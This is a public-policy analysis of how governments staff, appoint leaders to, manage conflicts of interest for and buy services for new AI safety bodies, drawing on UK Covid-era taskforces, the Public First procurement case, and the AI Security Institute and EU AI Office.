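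The National Audit Office found that by December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, of whom 79.9, about 40%, had come from outside the civil service. Test and Trace was a less encouraging case, with 2,239 consultants making up 45% of its central staff in April 2021, according to Civil Service World's *NHS Test and Trace still ‘heavily reliant’ on consultants, NAO says* (2021). That was 75 more than in December, although the programme had told MPs that the number would fall markedly. Its managers blamed low government pay and a shortage of data scientists and other specialists in the civil service. An AI body faces both problems, and if it fills its gaps with consultants, it may be unable to do the work when they leave.

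In its September 2023 progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that its researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, after 11 weeks of recruitment. It had started with one researcher with three years of experience, whom the technology secretary had personally recruited in April.

The taskforce hired quickly, but total years of experience is a poor measure of its staffing. Ten people with five years each have 50 years between them, and so do two professors with 25 each. The total doesn't show how many people are working there or how long they have agreed to stay. Some of the taskforce's best-known recruits were part-time or temporary. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge was to help shape the research programme in the run-up to the summit. Part-time academics can be very useful to a new unit, but a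 better measure would give the number of full-time researchers, the length of their contracts and the number of evaluations they had finished. The report did name the organisations its researchers had come from, including DeepMind and Microsoft, which at least let outsiders ask about their independence.

### Hiring technical staff without a competition for each post

The more lasting British achievement was an arrangement to hire technical staff under an exception. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted normally went from application to starting work in about a week. No ordinary competition could move that fast, and requesting a separate exception for each researcher would also have been slow.

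The two bodies devised what the Commission calls class approvals. The Commission approved a type of role in advance and set conditions on how AISI assessed candidates, including several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then hire a small number of people within those limits and report back. After monitoring the results, the Commission expanded the pilot, raised the department's allowance of exceptions and offered the method to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director) and above. Most technical staff are more junior, so the public sees little of the hiring the scheme was designed for.

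Class approvals drop the public advert but keep the test of ability. That seems sensible for a specialised job where interviews can reveal much about a candidate's skill. The case would be weaker for a director, because judgement and independence are harder to test and people are more likely to suspect favouritism.

The AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts require security vetting. By 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, more than half of them technical.

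*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. As evidence it cites the Civil Service Commission's article, the regulator's account of its own pilot, which gives no figures for hiring times, complaints or departures. The size of the team supports the claim, but nobody has published an independent assessment of the recruitment method.

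The European AI Office hired technology specialists as contract agents when it opened in 2024. This spared it an EU-wide competition, but EU staff rules normally limit such posts to EU citizens. Some members of the European Parliament questioned how the Commission was choosing the office's leaders and whether outsiders could compete. In May 2024 the Commission filled the top job quickly by appointing Lucilla Sioli, one of its own directors. It struggled to recruit an outside scientist as lead scientific adviser, a post it advertised later and still hadn't filled in the summer of 2025, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were about to take effect.

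### Appointments that went wrong or raised questions

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST, the American standards institute, objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had relevant experience, having led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. But according to VentureBeat, some staff feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity, and some threatened to resign. One source complained that the hiring had been rushed. The Commerce Department announced the appointment the next month.

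The story relied on anonymous sources and did not establish how many people objected, so it is weak evidence of a revolt. An open competition could have addressed the complaint about haste, but not the one about Christiano's beliefs, because a fair panel might have chosen him anyway. Publishing the criteria in advance would have let NIST's scientists debate what the job required before there was a candidate to object to.

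The renamed American centre lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and dismissed that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The next, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months. A department official indicated that everyone had understood his appointment to be interim from the start, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), but news coverage treated his departure as the unexpected loss of a permanent head. If the official was right, publishing an end date would have prevented that impression.

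Commerce officials expected to name a new director within weeks of Fall's departure. On 8 November, 111 days after the department confirmed the resignation, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the centre as acting head alongside his own job. The department had filled the post twice in one month, but the vacancy that followed lasted longer than many open competitions. The reasons for the April dismissal are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether a slower selection would have prevented it.

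AISI's leadership has also changed, though with fewer gaps. Ollie Ilott, the first director, moved to a more senior post in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly the AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Ilott became head of the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Beaumont returned to GCHQ that month. Henry de Zoete was appointed director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

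Burnikell had been head of safety in the original 2023 taskforce and had risen through the institute. De Zoete came from outside it, although he had helped set it up while he was AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister. In March 2026 the technology department had given him a part-time post as an AI and investment adviser. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked whether the department had advertised that job or considered anyone else. The department did not answer either question but said it had followed the civil service recruitment rules.

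There is no evidence of favouritism here, and a Labour government had little political reason to favour a former Conservative adviser. The department may well have used a lawful exception. It could have said so in one sentence, but it did not, so the public had no way to judge.

The AI Security Institute did advertise the director's post. In *Director AISI*, it sought a proven leader of complex organisations who understood AI security risks or could learn about them quickly. It described the director as an equal partner of a chief research officer, a post it advertised separately. UKTN's report on the August appointments did not cover how the government chose de Zoete, and the advert alone does not prove that he won the competition.

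In September, Jade Leung, a former OpenAI governance lead, stepped down for personal reasons as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new advisory role alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Moving Leung to a smaller role kept some of the institute's early knowledge at little cost, but it did not replace a full-time technical leader.

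### A fast appointment that officials can defend

For technical staff, the department should agree a class approval with the recruitment regulator before the hiring rush begins. A leader needs a more public process, but it can still fit into about a month:

1. Write the job description and the criteria, and publish them. Officials produced a description of the Test and Trace job overnight, so two days is realistic. Record the equality assessment at the same time.
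2. Advertise for two weeks. Recruiters and ministers can go on approaching good candidates while the advert is open, as long as everyone applies in the same way.
3. Interview for about a week, with at least one panel member from outside the department and the AI industry. Panel members should disclose any past work with a candidate, and somebody else should lead that candidate's final interview. The Coupe ruling does not require this, but it costs nothing.
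4. Use the remaining week to check private interests and settle any sale of shares or recusal before the announcement.
5. Appoint the winner for a fixed term, publish the end date and state plainly whether the post is interim.
6. If the post is to become permanent, start the full competition as soon as the interim leader arrives. Bingham's term was six months, or about 183 days. The search for a permanent head of the health protection body took 200, so a nine-month term would be safer.

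## Handling private financial interests

People who understand a new technology early often have a financial stake in it. If a government rejects them all, it has to choose from people who know less, but if it hires them without conditions, they may end up judging their own investments. A deadline makes these conflicts harder to resolve, because shares in a private start-up can take months to sell.

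### Kinds of conflict and their remedies

Officials usually distinguish actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest. Suppose the head of an AI safety body owns shares in a developer. She has an actual conflict when she has to decide whether to publish a critical evaluation of that developer's model. The conflict is only potential if the body has no dealings with the developer yet but may test its models next year. If she has sold the shares but outsiders can't tell, they may reasonably think she still stands to gain, which is a perceived conflict. A perceived conflict can harm the body's legitimacy as much as an actual one, but evidence of the sale would resolve it.

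The remedies below run from the mildest to the strongest, with rough times for a senior appointment.

| Remedy | What happens | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The person tells the department about relevant interests | A day or two | Officials must keep the record current and use it |
| Publication | The department puts the interests on a public register | A few days | Some candidates dislike the loss of privacy |
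| Recusal | The person stays out of decisions that touch the interest | A day to agree, then continuous | The body loses its leader's judgement on those decisions |
| Blind trust | A trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what is in them | Weeks or months | Legal fees, and little benefit if nobody can trade the assets |
| Divestment | The person sells the holding or gives it away | Days for listed shares, often months for private ones | Tax and lost gains, so some candidates withdraw |
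| Refusal | The government appoints somebody else | A new search | The candidate's knowledge |

A declaration is useful only if the people making decisions see it. The business department told the National Audit Office that its personnel staff and the Vaccine Taskforce's programme office shared a register of conflicts every week. Weekly updates make sense when a unit's list of possible suppliers changes quickly. By December 2020, 38 people in the taskforce, probably close to a fifth of its staff, had registered at least one conflict, but that total does not show how serious the conflicts were or how often anyone stepped out of a decision.

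Other parts of Whitehall kept poorer records. Spotlight on Corruption, a British campaign group, learned from the Cabinet Office that it had no central system for collecting declarations of interests. Lord Agnew, a minister there, had properly declared his shares in the AI company Faculty, and auditors found no sign that he was involved in the three contracts worth £2.9 million that public bodies gave the company. But officials had checked only one of the contracts for conflicts of interest, and that check found none, although his shareholding was public knowledge.

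Published registers also vary in how much they reveal. The *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, leaves out personal shareholdings, which people at the agency disclose only privately. The House of Lords Childhood Vaccinations Committee's *Declarations of Interests* (2026) shows that one member held 80 AstraZeneca shares worth about £10,000, so readers can see that the sum is modest and decide how much it matters.

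The owner of a blind trust knows what went into it, which limits the protection it offers. If the trust starts with shares in one start-up and there are no buyers for them, the owner can assume they are still there. A blind trust works better for a large portfolio of listed shares, which the trustee can gradually replace.

When an official cannot sell shares that create a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy is to keep them out of the decisions affected. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had previously worked for the drug company GSK. The Government Office for Science records that he held GSK shares until March 2021 because of a mandatory holding period. During that time the Vaccine Taskforce was negotiating with GSK and its partner Sanofi for a vaccine. The government said he had no input into commercial decisions on vaccines.

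### Ian Hogarth and the AI taskforce

Hogarth's investments overlapped with the AI taskforce's work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, his agreement with the permanent secretary took effect on 14 June 2023. Its main terms were that he would not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work, would step out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and would not pass non-public information to outside interests.

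The department judged that four of Hogarth's investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the taskforce's scope. Anthropic and Stability AI build AI models, Conjecture works on AI safety and Lakera sells security tools for AI systems. Hogarth disposed of his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also gave up his investment in Faculty, although the department considered it out of scope. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it.

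Under the most unusual term, Hogarth sold his shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, even if they were worth more by the time of the sale. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June and £150,000 in October, he would receive £100,000 and the buyer would gain £50,000. This removed any profit from later events, including the taskforce's own decisions, and meant that a slow sale need not delay his start. It also made the buyer's identity important, because a friend or business partner could have received the gain. There is no sign that this happened, but the register does not name the buyers.

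Hogarth remained a general partner at his venture capital firm, Plural. He stayed out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. He could also keep several directorships, and other investments that the department considered unrelated. One directorship was at Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. A chair of a computing or AI body could reasonably be asked to explain that role, and the register does not include the department's reasons for allowing it.

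The recusal term was also narrow because it covered only purchases. An AI safety body's decisions about which models to test, how hard to test them and what to publish may be worth more to a company. The ban on related investments removed most of this problem, but extending the recusal to evaluations of any company in which Plural had a stake would still have been easy.

When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023, it promised that he would divest personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, but it didn't name the companies. It also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. The department was still putting safeguards in place that October, so for most of the taskforce's founding period the public could not check whether these promises were being kept.

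The later register, updated by the department in February 2025, named the five companies and so answered the main question. It did not give the size of the holdings, the dates of the sales or the details of the Stability AI arrangement, or name the investments that the department had ruled out of scope. Those rulings depended on the permanent secretary's judgement. The agreement was fairly strict, and the department would have answered much of the criticism by publishing a single page in the first week that listed the companies and a deadline for each sale.

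### Kate Bingham and the Vaccine Taskforce

Bingham was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture capital firm that builds and invests in biotechnology companies. In January 2025 she confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the health department and the Cabinet Office had examined her position. She left several boards and committees, and her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in a company making a Covid-19 vaccine.

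The restrictions affected people who had not taken the job. One publicly traded fund had to stop buying and selling in the biosciences for a considerable time. The pause hurt the fund because investors compared its performance with an index that rose sharply on news of Covid vaccines. Bingham's term was six months partly because her firm had just raised a new fund in which she was a "key person", meaning that its investors could suspend it if she stayed away. A government that wants someone in a similar position for two years should expect a harder negotiation.

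Critics found gaps in these arrangements. In July 2020 the firm announced a $65 million (£49 million) investment, backed by British taxpayers, in one of its funds. Stewart (2020), in *Vaccine taskforce chief may benefit from £49m UK investment*, reported questions over whether Bingham would gain from it. The government said she had "stepped away" from the firm, but Labour politicians wanted to know what that meant, according to Pharmafile's *Head of UK vaccine taskforce grilled over government investment* (2020). The phrase could mean that she had given up her share of the profits, or only that she was missing a few meetings. Her firm had promised not to invest in vaccine makers, but that promise did not cover public money going into the firm.

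The restriction also did not match the taskforce's work. The firm held shares in Alchemab and Adimab, two companies involved in developing antibody treatments for Covid-19, according to Pharmafile's *Head of UK's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce faces questions over biotech fund* (2020). Neither was a vaccine company, but the taskforce also handled antibodies for people whose immune systems could not respond to a vaccine, and Bingham had argued for keeping them in its remit. An AI body's scope can grow in the same way, for example from testing models to buying computing power, so officials should recheck everyone's interests whenever the scope changes, as the 2023 announcement about Hogarth promised.

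Stewart also reported an allegation that Bingham had revealed sensitive information at a private investors' conference, and noted that she was married to a Treasury minister, Jesse Norman. A different Treasury minister sat on the vaccine spending panel. None of this shows that she steered a decision to benefit herself, and her restrictions were stricter than much of the coverage suggested. Publishing the restrictions in May 2020 would have let people compare them with the coverage.

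### Advisers and contractors outside the ordinary rules

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, handled its scientific leader's financial interests by keeping him outside the civil service. Moncef Slaoui, who had worked at GSK for 29 years, became its chief adviser in May 2020. The health department hired him as a consultant through a contractor, Advanced Decision Vectors, for $1.

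As a contractor, Slaoui was exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which carry criminal penalties. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2020) argued in an October letter that an employee would have had to disclose and divest every holding that presented a potential conflict, though the rules sometimes allow recusal or a waiver instead. Slaoui sold his options in Moderna, one of the vaccine developers, but kept about $10 million of GSK stock and remained a partner at Medicxi, a venture capital firm, according to Warren's office. Warp Speed had by then agreed to pay Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for their vaccine.

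Slaoui's shares were his retirement savings, and Gulf News' *Trump's vaccine czar has vast ties to drug industry, posing possible conflicts* quoted him as saying, "I cannot take the job if I have to sell them". This is good evidence that strict rules can lead a candidate to turn down a government job, but it doesn't show whether someone equally able would have accepted the rules.

Slaoui said in his defence that he gave advice and did not make decisions. Warren's office called this implausible for one of the two people in charge, and it had a point, because someone who helps choose the vaccine candidates and sets the strategy can influence the result without signing the contract. Public Citizen's *Vaccine Czar Should Be Subject to Conflict of Interest Code* described an ethics complaint arguing that he should have been a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers that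 brings them under the conflict rules. That would have been reasonable, because the category exists to let the government hire outsiders quickly for short periods.

The contract included some protections, as KPBS (2020) reported, but critics could not judge them at first. In September 2020, according to ProPublica's *Trump's vaccine czar refuses to give up stock in drug company*, the chairman of a House committee wrote to the contractor about possible undisclosed interests and threatened a subpoena. The arrangement had avoided a negotiation over Slaoui's shares in May, but he and his employer were still answering questions about it in the autumn.

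Europe's AI Office faced a related complaint about consultancies it had hired. In 2024 it hired Wavestone and Intellera, along with a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were complaining to the European Ombudsman that both consultancies had commercial interests in the rules. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

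The Commission's tender ruled out conflicting interests that might harm performance of the contract and asked bidders whether they had any. The dispute is therefore about whether a commercial partnership counts as one. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautions that ties to a company do not automatically create a conflict of interest. He thought the ties were not illegal but could be a political problem.

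The risk depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings and sometimes summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. Logistical work such as booking rooms poses little risk, but a summariser can influence the text by giving one objection a paragraph and another a sentence, and the people whose objection was shortened may never know. The AI Office could have had its own staff write the summaries, or published each one beside the original comments.

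The Commission has previously ended a consultancy's contract for a study on merger policy because people might see the result as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023). It did so during the Ombudsman's inquiry, after awarding the contract, when changing supplier was more disruptive than asking about possible bias before the award would have been.

In 2026, the European Commission made Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe its special envoy for industrial AI. He agreed to suspend his role on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that the Commission did not regard his Siemens role as a conflict, although some lawmakers said the company had tried to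 weaken the AI Act. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, also listed his board seats at an energy supplier to data centres and at the investment fund Temasek.

In September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer a letter that campaign groups sent in June, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The appointment itself was not the inquiry's immediate subject. A two-page reply explaining why Siemens was acceptable might have avoided the inquiry.

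### An example with three holdings

Suppose a government wants to appoint a head of its AI safety body within a month. The candidate owns £200,000 of shares in a private AI developer, a 5% stake in a start-up that sells AI evaluations, and £200,000 in a broad technology fund.

The head of the safety body should sell her shares in the developer. The body will test the developer's models, so recusal would keep her out of some of its most important work. The sale may take longer than a month, but before she starts she can sign an agreement that fixes the price at the shares' value on the day of her appointment. Until the sale is complete, a deputy should make every decision about the developer, and the department should publish the deadline for the sale.

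The start-up stake is smaller but harder to deal with. Keeping her out of contracts with the start-up would leave most of the problem unsolved, because the body's other decisions could change the stake's value. Releasing free testing software could take away the start-up's customers, and advising ministers to require outside evaluations could sharply increase demand for its services. She should sell this stake too, perhaps back to the founders. If nobody will buy it, she can irrevocably assign any proceeds to a charity and resign any directorship, and the body should not buy from the company during her term. That last condition is unfair to the start-up's other owners, so she should ask them before accepting the post.

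She can probably keep the fund. If the developer's parent company makes up 4% of it, her indirect holding is £8,000. A 25% rise in the parent's share price would earn her £2,000 through the fund, compared with £50,000 through her direct holding. She should declare the fund, and its name should appear on the register. But a few large companies often dominate a technology fund. If AI developers and chipmakers make up half of hers, she should move the money into a fund that covers the whole stock market, which normally takes a few days. American ethics rules similarly give wide exemptions to diversified funds and narrower ones to funds concentrated in one sector.

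Capital gains tax can make it expensive for officials to sell their assets. The US government lets many appointees postpone this tax when ethics officials require a sale, but special government employees do not qualify. A short-term adviser with a large gain may therefore owe more tax at the time of sale than a permanent official.

### Leaving for industry

Conflicts also arise when somebody leaves, because the hope of a job can influence decisions made before the offer. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA when officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. He had also represented the Prime Minister in preparations for the 2023 AI summit and been vice chair of the AI taskforce's expert advisory board. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament's science committee that the department had agreed terms in August under which Clifford could remain chair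 while taking no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, became public on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers whether a conflict could ever be too significant for recusal to resolve (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Officials had privately found the terms workable, but Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah said "questions remain".

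He stayed on as chair until 6 November under tighter terms. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying them, and it could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during those two months. A research funder with many possible partners could accept that restriction. An AI safety body under the same restriction could not have signed a testing agreement with one of the leading developers, so its head would have had to leave at once.

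McDonald's reply described the safeguards in detail but gave no threshold for when recusal is too weak. A practical test would be to go through the decisions the body plans to make in the next six months and mark those the person would have to recuse themselves from. If these include the body's main work, someone else should do the job.

Britain's main cooling-off rules are the Business Appointment Rules, which cover ministers, civil servants and special advisers. Those in the most senior posts must seek advice on outside jobs for two years after leaving, and normally may not lobby the government during that time. Officials can impose a waiting period or limit what the person does for the new employer. The old advisory committee, which had no power to punish anyone, closed in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving the most senior officials, and the Prime Minister's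 independent adviser on standards took over those involving former ministers. Departments handle junior staff themselves. Breaking the rules is still not a crime, although the government now expects a former minister who seriously breaks them to give up severance pay. For an outside chair who is not a civil servant, any restrictions depend mainly on the terms of appointment, so the department has to include them from the start.

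American law is tougher on contacts with government but does not generally stop former officials from taking private jobs. A former employee may never represent a new employer to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year, or two years for the most senior. President Biden's ethics pledge extended the one-year ban to two years for political appointees, but President Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025. A separate law requires employees to stop working on matters that affect a company as soon as they start negotiating for a job there. These rules also cover people whom agencies borrow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but may not cover a contractor in Slaoui's position.

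Someone has to check whether people follow the rules. An EU Ombudsman inquiry into 15 EU agencies found that only four monitored whether former staff were obeying restrictions on their later work, according to Gazette.ie's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman*.

A long ban could discourage the AI evaluators a body most needs. A researcher who had to wait six months without pay after a two-year contract would earn nothing for a fifth of the 30 months. The body could pay people while they wait, which would add a quarter to the original salary bill, or require the wait only of the few who have seen a company's most valuable secrets. Everyone else could tell their manager when job talks begin and immediately lose access to confidential material about the prospective employer and its rivals.

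## Buying without open competition

An official's private interests matter most when public money starts going to suppliers, and a new AI safety body has to hire suppliers early because its own staff cannot do all the work. Open competition is the usual protection, since a supplier with a friend in the department still has to beat its rivals on published criteria. But a tender takes weeks, so officials working towards a summit have a strong incentive to choose a supplier without one, which in Britain is called a direct award.

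### What an AI safety body buys

Computing power can be the largest purchase, and it is the easiest to put out to tender because several cloud companies sell similar services. Evaluations are harder to tender because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them also work for the developers. For red-teaming, in which experts attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses, the body may need a virologist or a professional hacker for only a few days. These contracts are small, but the expert may need security clearance.

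Research usually comes from universities and non-profits, which governments tend to fund through grants. Advice ranges from contract law to communications. Governments can buy it quickly, since most consultancies can start within days, but it is hard to judge afterwards. The main British court case on urgent buying concerned an advice contract for focus groups.

### When urgency excuses a competition

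Until February 2025, departments bought under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which allowed a direct award in an emergency. O'Farrell (2021), a High Court judge, explained the conditions in *Good Law Project v Cabinet Office*. The urgency had to be extreme, result from events that the department could not foresee and had not caused, and leave too little time for even a shortened competition. The department could then buy only what was strictly necessary. Judges interpreted these conditions strictly, and if somebody challenged the award, the department had to prove that it had met them.

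Judges consider how long a competition takes, including writing the documents and assessing the bids. In *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, the Court of Appeal (Burnett, Coulson and Carr, 2022) cited a Scottish case about de-icing salt. The courts had accepted that an emergency justified the Scottish ministers buying salt directly from INEOS one winter. The ministers could not rely on the same excuse the next winter, because they had ignored the warnings of the first. An AI body that skipped a competition before its first summit would similarly find it harder to defend doing so before the second.

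The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* governs purchases begun on or after 24 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Practical guidance on direct awards under the Procurement Act 2023*. The Act keeps the old test in slightly different words and requires more publicity.

| | 2015 regulations | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency required | Extreme, from events the buyer could not foresee and did not cause | "Extreme and unavoidable", which again means neither foreseeable nor the buyer's doing |
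| How much the department can buy | Only what is strictly necessary | The same, with a separate purchase for longer-term needs |
| Notice before a direct award | Optional | Compulsory, with reasons |
| Conflicts of interest | "Appropriate measures" to prevent them | A written assessment before the notice |
| Shortest urgent open tender | 15 days | 10 days |
| Foreseeable threats to life or public safety | No separate rule | Ministers can make regulations that allow direct awards |

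Under the government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, urgency counts as avoidable if the buyer has "simply not allowed sufficient time" to replace an existing contract. The power to make regulations covers emergencies that officials could have foreseen, but the government expects to use it rarely. A summit would not qualify because it is not a threat to life.

The Act also lets officials compare suppliers quickly before a direct award. They can send the requirement to a few suppliers, ask each for a price and a plan, and then choose. The *Guidance* makes clear that this does not weaken the department's right to rely on urgency, which should reassure officials who fear that contacting several companies would prove there had been time for a full tender.

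US federal contracting law has a similar exception for unusual and compelling urgency. Agencies cannot use it to make up for a lack of planning, and a contract awarded under it normally cannot last longer than a year.

### What the auditors found in 2020

During the pandemic, departments across the UK government relied on the urgency rule at once. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that departments and their agencies had awarded over 8,600 contracts worth £18.0 billion by 31 July 2020, including £17.3 billion in new contracts. They awarded £10.5 billion of the new contracts, or 61% by value, without any competition. Another £6.7 billion went directly to suppliers on framework agreements, which are standing arrangements with companies that have already competed for a place. Almost £0.2 billion, about 1%, was awarded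 through competitive bidding for a particular job.

The auditors accepted that the government had the legal power to buy this way, but they criticised its records. Several of the 20 contracts they examined had no proper explanation of why the department had used the emergency rule, why it had picked that supplier or how it had dealt with possible conflicts of interest. One was a data contract with Faculty, the AI company in which Lord Agnew held shares, and the public body had not recorded why it chose the company.

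In a press notice, the National Audit Office (2020) named two suppliers that started work long before they had a contract. Deloitte's £3.2 million contract to help buy PPE was signed on 21 July but took effect from 14 March, 129 days earlier. A contract with Public First, an opinion research company, came 94 days after its effective date. Until the two sides agree the terms, a department will find it harder to refuse payment for poor work.

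The PPE team awarded contracts worth £1.5 billion to 71 suppliers before it standardised its financial and company checks. By November, 62 of those contracts had been delivered and three cancelled. The team also ran the High Priority Lane for well-connected suppliers, and many contracts were published late.

The Cabinet Office's instructions were partly at fault. Its March 2020 note told departments to keep records, but did not explain the particular risks of buying without competition, such as bias. The auditors recommended further guidance and wanted the government to find ways to use competition even in extremely urgent purchases. The 2023 Act's provision for quick comparisons partly meets that second aim.

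The NAO did not judge whether the contracts were good value for money. It chose its 20 contracts because they looked risky, often after press coverage or complaints, so the sample does not show how common the problems were. As in Lord Agnew's case, the auditors found no evidence that ministers with possible conflicts of interest had taken part in the decisions. They also found adequate documents for some contracts. The report is therefore weak evidence of favouritism but much stronger evidence of poor record-keeping, which left the auditors unable to confirm that departments had controlled the risks.

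### Public First and the two courts

The Public First contract later produced the leading case on whether a hurried award can be unlawful because it looks biased. At the end of February 2020, ministers needed to know how the public understood their health messages. Public First already had focus groups planned for the evening of 27 February, and officials switched them to Covid-19. The next day Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser and a friend of the company's founders, strongly recommended keeping the company on. Alex Aiken, the senior official in charge of government communication, agreed. The contract was worth up to £840,000, and the government paid about £564,000.

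The Good Law Project, a campaign group, took the government to court. The judge, O'Farrell, rejected its argument that the Cabinet Office had no right to make a direct award, because the emergency was real and even the fastest competition would have taken weeks when officials needed results within days. She also accepted the six-month term, because nobody in spring 2020 knew how long the crisis would last and the government paid only for the work it ordered.

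She also did not think that Cummings's friendships made the award unlawful. People in a small industry often know each other, and his experience made him well placed to judge who could do the work. She nevertheless found apparent bias because nobody had considered another company. Officials had not searched the government's database of more than 300 research suppliers. They had briefed Public First by telephone, using a guide written for another agency, and she saw no evidence that they could not have briefed others in the same way. Given the friendships, she thought officials needed a clear record of objective reasons for their choice.

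Proud (2021), a barrister who was acting for the government in related cases, pointed out in *Direct award of Covid-related contract to Public First* that the judge in this ruling must have assumed officials had time to consider other companies, even though they had no time for a tender. A later court would have to decide whether an emergency could be so extreme that even a quick comparison was impossible.

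In January 2022 the Court of Appeal reversed the finding of bias. The appeal judges agreed with O'Farrell that the direct award was lawful. But she thought that urgency excused officials only from holding a tender, not from showing that they had chosen fairly. The appeal court thought this contradicted her own ruling on urgency. It reasoned that if the law let the minister negotiate with one company, a fair-minded observer would not suspect bias merely because he had done so. Otherwise, it said, judges would be creating a "procurement regime-light" that Parliament had never enacted.

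The two courts also treated the officials' evidence differently. Catherine Hunt, who led the government's research on public attitudes, had testified that only Public First and one other company could do the work on the necessary scale. O'Farrell gave this little weight because it had not been part of the original decision, and she also doubted it. The appeal judges said that nothing contradicted Hunt's evidence and that officials did not need a written record from the time. The imaginary observer knows all the facts that emerge in court, so a good explanation given later can still remove the suspicion.

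The appeal judges also doubted whether the law on apparent bias applied to a direct award, because a minister hiring a contractor is not judging an application or a dispute. The judges did not decide the point, since both parties had argued the case on the assumption that the law applied. The High Court took a similar view of recruitment the following month, when it ruled on the appointments of Harding and Coupe.

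Burnett and his colleagues settled the law, but O'Farrell's approach is better practical advice. Calling two other agencies would probably have taken an hour, whereas defending the decision took the government 18 months. The NAO also criticised the missing records, even though the award was lawful. The appeal ruling helps only a department whose urgency is genuine. An AI body that fails the urgency test will have to defend both the lack of competition and any friendship with the supplier.

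The 2023 Act has since brought back part of what O'Farrell wanted. Officials must normally write an assessment of any conflicts of interest before they publish the notice of a direct award. If they know of something, such as an old friendship, that might lead a reasonable person to wrongly suspect a conflict, they must also record how they will show that there isn't one.

### A £5 million contract before a summit

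Suppose ministers announce a summit 140 days away, the same amount of time Hogarth had in 2023. An AI safety body wants to spend £5 million on outside evaluations of several frontier models and present the results at the summit. Its staff already know a good supplier.

The department almost certainly cannot use urgency to justify awarding the contract directly, because the government's own ministers set the deadline. It might argue that the Prime Minister's office chose the date without consulting it, but that would not help much, because 140 days is long enough for a competition. No court has ruled on a summit deadline, but the salt case and the official guidance both suggest that this one would fail the test.

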